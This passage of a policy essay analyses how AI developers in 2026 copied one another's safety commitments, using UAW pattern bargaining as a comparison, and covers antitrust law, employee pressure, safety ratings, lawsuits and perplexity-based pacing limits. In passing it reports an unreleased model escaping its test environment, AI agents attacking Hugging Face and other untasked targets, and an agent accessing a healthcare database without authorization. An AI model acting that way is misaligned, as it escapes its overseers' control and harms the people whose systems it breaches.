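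The administration's attitude to the most capable models changed after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of a process for releasing such models to the public "after they've been proven safe". The June executive order was milder. It created a voluntary arrangement for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

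On 12 June the government used export controls to bar people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every user's citizenship, and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, which the government had requested, ended eight days later.

One interpretation of these events, given in Lawfare's title, is that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. No statute requires a company to get official permission before selling an AI model, but after June a developer had good reason to think that the government could stop a release it disliked, and may therefore treat a government request as an order.

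The government denies that it has created a licensing system, and the June order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Developers choose whether to join the arrangement, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in response to a request. The government imposed the export controls under a separate, older power, which it can use whether or not a company has joined.

The denial is accurate about the order, but developers learn little from it about what happens if they refuse. A formal licensing system would give them published standards, deadlines and a way to appeal. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not disclose how the arrangement works. So developers face some of the pressure of licensing without knowing what they must do to comply.

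In 1967 the UAW stopped Ford's sales while its competitors kept selling, and the government did roughly the same to Anthropic for 19 days. No other outside body has used that much power over a frontier developer. But the union told GM and Chrysler exactly what Ford had accepted, so they knew what they had to match. OpenAI could learn from Anthropic's experience that refusing the government might be expensive, but not which safeguards would be enough.

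Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the transparency laws his company supported in California, New York and Illinois are no longer enough. He proposes mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, with safeguards against arbitrary or politically biased decisions. Such rules would presumably burden Anthropic less than a smaller rival, but they would also give every developer the same published test to meet.

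### When a union loses its antitrust protection

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Workers who join a union agree not to compete with each other on wages, so Congress exempted ordinary union activity from these laws in 1914 and again in 1932. The courts later protected many agreements between unions and employers. Without these protections, the UAW could hardly have used its contract with one carmaker as the model for its contracts with the others.

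The Supreme Court limited the protection in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). A small coal company accused the miners' union of conspiring with the large mine operators to drive small ones out of business. According to the company, the union had agreed to stop resisting machines that replaced miners, and the large operators had agreed to raise wages and pay more into the union's welfare fund as productivity rose. The union was also allegedly to demand the same terms from all other operators, whether or not they could afford them.

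A large mechanized mine needs less labour per ton of coal than a small mine, so the same raise adds less to its cost per ton. If the small mine closes, the large one may gain enough customers to more than make up for the raise.

The Court held that a union may settle with one group of employers and then, in its own interest, seek the same terms from others. The union loses its antitrust exemption if it has agreed with the first group to impose those terms on the rest. Even then, an employer who challenges the deal must prove that it broke antitrust law.

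Whether the same wage at two companies is lawful can therefore depend on what the union promised the first one. In 1999 Ford saw advantages in a pattern that would hurt GM more than itself. Ford could lawfully hope for that outcome while the union demanded the same terms from GM. But if the union had promised Ford that it would demand them, both Ford and the union could have been in legal trouble.

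### Safety agreements between AI developers

AI developers have no exemption like the one for unions. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) explains how American courts would judge their agreements. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

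A joint pause is risky under competition law because it restricts output. Felstead considers four versions from an earlier proposal by Alaga and Schuett, and discusses other ways for developers to cooperate.

| What the developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone to pause, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They agree that all will pause if one company's model fails a safety test | High, because a court may see an agreement to restrict output |
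| Each hires the same auditor and promises to pause if a rival's model fails | Considerable, though objective tests and an independent auditor would help the defence |
| Each pauses because a law requires it | None |
| They test one another's models or share reports of incidents | Probably low, if they keep prices and product plans out of it |
| They agree on a minimum price for safer models, or divide customers between them | Very high, even if the aim is to pay for safety work |

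Contracting through an auditor would not solve the competition-law problem, because a court could still see this as an agreement between the companies, arranged through a third party. If Anthropic's model failed, OpenAI would have to stop work under a contract it had signed expecting Anthropic to sign a similar one.

By the same reasoning, Anthropic's published promise to match a rival's better safeguards is probably safe under competition law, because Anthropic made it alone. The legal risk would rise if Anthropic and OpenAI privately assured each other that they would both delay their models.

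A promise in OpenAI's charter could cross this line. If a careful rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI says it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it can hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the charter says OpenAI will work out the details in agreements.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, takes the view that most cooperation on testing would probably survive a legal challenge, but that the fear of one may discourage companies from cooperating. Felstead suggests that this fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. The companies also had a commercial reason to keep unreleased models from a rival, which could explain the choice on its own. Still, Anthropic has asked regulators to say what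 they would allow.

Legal caution could also weaken Anthropic's promises that depend on what its rivals do. Some of those promises apply only if Anthropic has strong evidence about its rivals' safeguards, and the most useful evidence would concern unreleased models. If the companies exchange release dates or pricing plans along with safety results, a court may treat the exchange as a way of reducing competition.

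#### Proposed reforms

Felstead's first proposal is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act already guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to qualifying research projects. It also lets companies that notify the government limit their liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The act covers organizations that develop standards too, so it could help the industry standards body proposed in 2026.

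This act does not protect agreements to restrict output, so it probably wouldn't cover a joint pause. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would create a similar exemption for information and assistance concerning the risks of frontier AI models. It would clearly help developers warn one another about a dangerous ability, but an agreement to stop training might not count as "assistance".

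The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act sooner by issuing guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Those guidelines had offered safe zones, including one for companies that together held no more than 20% of a market, but the leading AI developers would probably exceed that limit. New guidelines could include a safe zone for AI safety research. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

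Guidance would not fully protect the developers, because private companies and individuals bring most antitrust suits and a later administration could withdraw it. An exemption could protect them too much, by letting the largest developers agree to impose a testing programme on everyone. A programme that costs $50 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.25% of the revenue of one that earns $20 billion. A small rival might then have the same complaint as the coal company in *Pennington*.

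The developers can avoid much of this risk by lobbying together for a law. In *Pennington* the Court also held that joint efforts to influence public officials do not violate antitrust law, even if they are meant to eliminate competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore campaign together for a statute that makes every frontier developer pause after a failed safety test, although they could be taken to court for signing a contract with the same terms.

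## Pressure from employees, raters and the courts

The UAW asked every carmaker for the same terms, could shut down a company that refused, and sent its members back to work once the company signed. No private group has done all of this to AI developers. Employees of AI developers can seriously harm their companies but have rarely united behind a safety demand. Raters ask every company the same questions but can't attach serious consequences to a low grade. A court could stop several developers at once, but none has so far.

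### What employees asked for

The most powerful threat by employees of an AI developer was over who should lead the company, not over safeguards. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter warning that they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

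The letter resembled a strike threat because the board could meet the employees' demand at once, and they would stay if it did. But the demand concerned the management of one company, so there were no terms for rivals to match. The employees also used their power against the nonprofit board that was supposed to restrain the company. The episode is good evidence that they had leverage, but it gives little reason to think they would use it for safety.

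A dispute in 2024 came closer to setting a pattern. In May, Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. Altman apologized within days, and the company soon released most former employees from the promise. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked all advanced AI companies not to use such agreements to silence people with concerns about risk. In July, Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, according to the Future of Life Institute.

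Anthropic followed OpenAI in about two months, less time than OpenAI had taken to follow Anthropic's first safety framework. Anthropic gave up little by making the change, and departing employees could check it by reading their own severance agreements.

Two years later, not every developer had adopted the term. The institute gave nine companies a score out of 10 for whether their policies let people report safety concerns despite such agreements. Anthropic and Google got 9, OpenAI got 7 and the other six got zero. A zero may mean only that the institute found no information, but the institute also reported that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

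In July 2026, 1,171 employees of rival frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They made a single request of the US government, rather than their employers, asking it to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A statement that company leaders are happy to sign doesn't put much pressure on their companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI developer Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government, but the joint statement didn't require any company to do so.

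Documented effects of the statement are hard to find. In September, President Trump's resistance was still one of the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The statement may have made it easier for executives to call for a slowdown that month, because they knew senior people at rival companies had already signed the same text.

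Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, four months after joining from OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have begun to vest, although he still had equity in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

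Coxon did not offer to stay on any particular terms. He argued that researchers can see the danger but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought private companies should not make that decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

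Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with him, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Within about a week, several leading executives had called for a slowdown. Coxon's resignation probably affected the timing, but the executives also had a separate reason to call for one, because AI models had broken into real computer systems that summer.

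### Why a petition is weaker than a strike

A petition puts no pressure on an employer unless the signatories are willing to act if it is ignored. A resignation does hurt the employer, but it leaves little to bargain over. Striking carworkers would return if the company met their terms, so the company had a reason to agree. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, so Anthropic had little chance of winning him back with a new safeguard. Employees have the most bargaining power when many of them threaten to leave together and say what would make them stay.

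AI researchers may need far fewer people than a union to make such a threat. The UAW needed about 160,000 strikers to close Ford in 1967. Suppose 20 researchers know how to manage a company's largest training runs, and replacing them would take four months. If the company expects its next model to earn $2 billion a month, their departure would delay $8 billion in revenue.

A developer that loses researchers to a stricter rival has a reason to match that rival's safeguards. If they leave for a laxer rival because they find safety rules slow and annoying, the developer has a reason to relax its own.

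Acting together is expensive for the employees too. The UAW supported its strikers from a strike fund, while a researcher who quits may give up valuable shares and get no compensation. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against covered employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. These laws do not replace the income of an employee who resigns over a danger.

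The researchers' leverage may not last. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A company that could replace its researchers with AI would have much less to fear from a walkout.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute grades AI developers in its AI Safety Index, now in its fourth edition. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute sorted evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Most of the evidence was public, but the institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered.

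Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, though not every expert graded every domain. An A+ counts as 4.3 points and an F as zero. The institute averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score. It lets the experts decide how much each indicator matters, so a company can't calculate how much a particular improvement would raise its grade.

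Small changes in a score mean little. If one of five experts grading a domain raises a company from a D to a C, the domain score rises by 0.2 and the overall score by about 0.03. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between the last two editions, which was enough to take it from a C+ to a C.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
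| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | −0.11 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | – |

Four of the five companies that had a D or D− in December did worse in July, and the top three hardly moved. If low grades pushed companies to improve, those at the bottom should have improved most. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had the lowest grades for safety frameworks in December, and none had published a framework by June.

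### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The ranks exaggerate Meta's climb, since it had trailed xAI by only 0.07 points in December. The domain grades show more clearly what changed. The December grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Domain | Meta, December | Meta, July | xAI, December | xAI, July |
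|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | D | D− |
| Current harms | D+ | D− | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C− | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | D | F |
| Information sharing | D− | D+ | C | D |

Meta made some real improvements, running more internal and external evaluations and publishing a framework with more detail on how it identifies risks. Its grade fell only for current harms, where the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The overall comparison may therefore understate how much Meta improved on the older indicators.

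The law explains these changes better than the earlier grade does. Meta published its fuller framework as American and European legal deadlines approached. It is also developing a procedure for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, a phrase that also appears in California's SB 53. Meta would have had no particular reason to copy the statute's wording if it only wanted a better grade.

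If each letter grade is converted to points, about three-quarters of xAI's fall came from two domains, governance and information sharing. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the answers are also evidence for other indicators. The missing answers can't explain the whole fall, because the institute still used xAI's earlier answers about whistleblowing. The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company.

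One company may have stopped answering the rater's questions in response to a D grade. The UAW could strike GM without GM's cooperation, but the institute knows less about a company that refuses to cooperate and can do little about it except lower the grade.

The survey has had a clearer effect on disclosure. Announcing the December edition for the institute, Cumming (2025) wrote that five leading companies had taken part for the first time and provided critical new information. In 2026 Google and Meta used the survey to describe whistleblowing policies they had not fully published. A rating can therefore get companies to reveal existing practices even if it does not get them to adopt better ones.

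Bad grades also bring bad publicity. Axios headlined its report on the July edition *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But such news hurts a company only if customers or employees act on it. Even Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed a lack of regulation for the low grades in December, according to Fortune (2025).

Companies can also dispute what the index counts as safety. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A developer might reject the ban and still have good safeguards.

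### A lawsuit against five companies

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their models, even though their own leaders say AI could cause a catastrophe. It also lists recent incidents, including one in which an AI agent accessed an Australian government healthcare database without authorization.

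The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order a company to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to the public's health and enjoyment, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The practices they call unlawful include building self-improving AI and developing artificial general intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

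The suit seeks the same order against five rivals at once. If the court granted it, none of the five would fall behind the other four by stopping, although Chinese developers could continue. The order would also harm the companies at least as much as a strike would.

No defendant had responded and no court had ruled when Bot Mutiny reported on the case the day after the filing. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property, which nonprofits can sometimes do by pointing to money they spent responding to the conduct they are challenging. The plaintiffs would also have to persuade a judge to halt much of an industry largely because of harm that has not happened yet.

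The case could discourage companies from being open about risk. The plaintiffs quote executives' warnings and a statement in Anthropic's share prospectus about the possible scale of an AI catastrophe. If such statements help the plaintiffs win a court order, the companies' lawyers will have a reason to advise publishing fewer of them.

#### Pressure on one company at a time

Several states have sued OpenAI but no other AI developer. In September Florida asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In October eight other states asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure they were aligned with human values. Both demands are narrower than a general halt, and Florida's would be easier for OpenAI to meet.

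After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. The break-in at Hugging Face had already given it a reason to stop, so the timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused the pause. Claims Journal quotes OpenAI's spokesman saying that policy should cover the entire industry, "not just one company". Ford could have made the same complaint in 1967, but the union then took Ford's terms to GM and Chrysler. To do the same, Florida would have to seek the same order against OpenAI's rivals.

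To keep California's attorney general from objecting to its restructuring in 2025, OpenAI agreed to add a director to its nonprofit foundation's board who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page. Its publishers suspect that OpenAI chose the date for public relations, since the appointment came amid an uproar over the company's safety practices. They may be right about the date, but the agreement already required OpenAI to appoint someone.

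California's attorney general had leverage over OpenAI because the company needed the state to let it restructure its nonprofit. Google and Anthropic had no such request, so the state could not use the same leverage to obtain a matching term from them.

Damages could affect more companies, because a verdict against one shows the others what similar conduct may cost. The Future of Life Institute cites a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, which is 375 times the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. A developer facing similar claims has a clear reason to improve its protections for children, but not necessarily its safeguards against biological weapons.

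Courts can also punish companies for matching one another. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs argued that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

### Customers, insurers and investors

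There is little evidence that customers reward companies for matching a stricter rival, and at least one large customer penalized a company for restricting the use of its model. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. A rival that saw this would have learned that it could lose military business by keeping similar limits.

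Price matters to private buyers too. According to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026), some American companies use Chinese open models to save money and to protect themselves from possible competition from the leading AI developers. Buyers may still prefer a careful supplier when price and quality are similar. Hospitals and banks, for instance, could require a safety framework or an outside test in their contracts. If enough large buyers asked for the same thing, a developer that refused would lose sales, as a carmaker did during a strike.

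Insurers could apply similar pressure by charging careless developers more, but they would need to measure the risk and be able to pay for a disaster. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November states that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, insurers may reward safeguards against ordinary losses, such as leaked customer data, while leaving the worst risks uninsured.

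Investors' reactions have been mixed. Global markets dipped on 14 September, after four leading American companies endorsed a possible pause. Investors were worried about the effect of a slowdown on the whole economy, so the dip is weak evidence of how they would treat one cautious company. Olson also reported that Anthropic was expected to seek a valuation of about $2 trillion, so investors evidently did not see its reputation for caution as a serious handicap. They may have been paying for its models and expected growth rather than its caution.

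Anyone who wanted to reward an AI company for matching a stricter rival would also need someone trustworthy to confirm that it had done so, whereas a carmaker's bank could read the union contract for itself. Anthropic has suggested METR as a possible outside evaluator, but industry sceptics object to financial and personal ties between the two.

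## Whether rivals followed the 2026 calls to slow down

Most of the safety terms that spread among AI developers before 2026 were a small burden on the companies that copied them. Slowing down could be a heavy one, because a developer that trains its next model later than its rivals may lose customers and researchers to them. In the two-developer game, losses of that kind were enough to make both companies lax. If rivals matched one another's slowdowns, that would be the best evidence so far that a burdensome commitment can spread without a law.

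### Support for a slowdown that binds everyone

By the summer of 2026 many senior people at the leading developers wanted a slower pace, but generally wanted someone to impose it on the whole field. The employees who signed the July statement addressed it to the US government. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that executives increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own.

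OpenAI had already slowed down a little by then. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Curi and colleagues reported that the pause covered only parts of its frontier work. OpenAI released Astra about two weeks later.

Early in September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui's (2026) *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Around the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much computing power. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing a training run, because it can use some of the machines to serve paying customers.

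### Nine hours in September

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the essay's direction was correct and the details needed working through.

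Nine hours looks very fast compared with the three days Ford took to copy GM's revised contract in 1953. But the three executives had agreed only that the industry should slow down, whereas Ford had copied raises that its workers could count in cents.

All three mentioned Amodei or his essay, so he clearly influenced what they said that day, but he probably had less influence on what they already believed. Altman had discussed a pause with his staff before the essay appeared, and every company had seen the break-in at Hugging Face and the reaction to Coxon's resignation. Congress was also threatening to act, with midterm elections 51 days away. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

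### One commitment and two proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

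His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first.

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent, which would be a large change from METR's four-week pilot earlier in the year.

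The second step needed government help, partly because of antitrust law. For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on models that improve themselves would be harder still.

Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. The one step Anthropic took alone did not require it to train any model more slowly. But evaluators could make a later promise to slow down easier to believe. In the two-developer game, a developer gained by cheating unless its rival had at least an 83% chance of catching it in time. Evaluators inside both companies could raise that chance if they were allowed to tell each company enough about the other.

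Amodei went further in his second essay, on 30 November, which proposed a law with five main elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. Under the law, the government could block a dangerous model's release, training or internal use. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

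Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require. If waiting disadvantages a company only when its rivals don't wait, it makes sense for Anthropic to accept a short period alone and a longer one under a law that binds everyone.

### What the companies did

| Company | Date in 2026 | Action | Likely cost to the company | Have rivals matched it? |
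|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 September | Promises to host embedded evaluators, who have since started work | Less secrecy | OpenAI did in November |
| Anthropic | 30 November | Announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | A later model | OpenAI had already paused some training |
| Anthropic | 30 November | Adopts a 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capabilities research | Slower research | Too early to judge |
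| OpenAI | August | Pauses parts of its frontier training | Later models | Anthropic announced a delay in November |
| OpenAI | September | Puts off its stock-market listing, citing safety work | Later access to investors' money | Anthropic kept preparing its own |
| OpenAI | 22 November | Publishes measurements of its models' progress | Rivals learn where it stands | Anthropic did on 4 December |
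| OpenAI | 30 November | Proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people | None until it adopts a limit | Too early to judge |
| Google | July to September | Hassabis proposes a standards body and endorses Amodei's essay | Little so far | OpenAI and Anthropic joined talks on the body |
| SpaceXAI | September | Musk endorses the essay and proposes that rivals test one another's models | Little so far | Unclear |
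| Meta | July | Its AI chief scientist signs the employees' statement | Little | Senior people at rivals signed too |
| Z.ai | August | Holds back a model's weights for two weeks of testing | A short delay | Unclear |

The delays in training are the most expensive of these actions, and OpenAI's came first. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by January.

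Anthropic did not present its delay as matching OpenAI's. Amodei said Anthropic had acted on its own initiative, without any incident or credible concern of one (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). But in September he had urged all frontier developers to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to them. Both companies could therefore have delayed because of the incident, without either copying the other.

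Lotz dates an OpenAI training delay to September, a month after Heath reported the first pause. This may have been a second delay or a continuation of the first. Either way, two close rivals each gave up some training time within about four months, and both acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so its voluntary policy did not require it to stop.

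It is unclear whether Google, SpaceXAI, Meta or the Chinese developers slowed any training after September. A company could slow down without announcing it, or endorse a slowdown and carry on as before. Z.ai's delay came before Amodei's essay, so the essay cannot have caused it.

Rivals also matched the promise to admit evaluators. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, and by November both companies were hosting outside assessors. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed evaluators.

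OpenAI was still pursuing faster research. Nine days after Altman endorsed Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared measurements and incident reporting, and listed building an automated AI researcher as part of its first main goal. OpenAI hopes the researcher will work on alignment, but it could also speed up the development that Amodei wants to slow.

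### A dispute over how to measure progress

The UAW could state a raise in cents per hour. Developers that want to limit the pace of AI need a comparable unit, and Pachocki (2026) proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. At each position in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. It is the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. Lower is better for both.

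Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that OpenAI measured its models on a collection of its own source code, and that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.7.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A developer would not cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Whether a company could proceed would then depend on its own safeguards, whereas OpenAI's earlier clause allowed OpenAI to loosen its requirements if a rival's safeguards were weak.

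In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the measure but points out that it covers only pretraining, although models also learn a great deal from reinforcement learning afterwards. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress over those years. Scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3, though the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the way OpenAI measured them may have produced the shape of the curve.

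Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their losses per token aren't directly comparable. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the page into 100 tokens and the other into 80 longer ones, their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25. A rule against going below 1.10 would stop the first company and let the second continue with an equally good model. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but the companies would still need to agree on a text, and OpenAI's rivals presumably cannot use its private source code.

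Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open models trained to reason, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a year of progress would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov is unsure that they would, since developers would put more effort into methods other than pretraining once a cap restricted it.

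On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The carmakers' two-tier contracts had a similar weakness, since they fixed wage rates but not labour costs.

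Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's own loss curve twelve days after OpenAI published its figures, crediting OpenAI and saying he was responding in kind. Pachocki had acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stood, so disclosing first put OpenAI at a real disadvantage. Anthropic's response is the clearest case of imitation in the episode, though Mowshowitz had publicly called on Anthropic to match the disclosure, and his criticism may have helped. Anthropic matched only the disclosure, and neither company has bound itself to a limit on loss.

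OpenAI broadened its proposal on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. Altman and Brockman's essay appeared a few hours after Amodei's second one. They can hardly have worked out the whole proposal in that time, but they may have timed its publication to follow his.

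### The planned standards body

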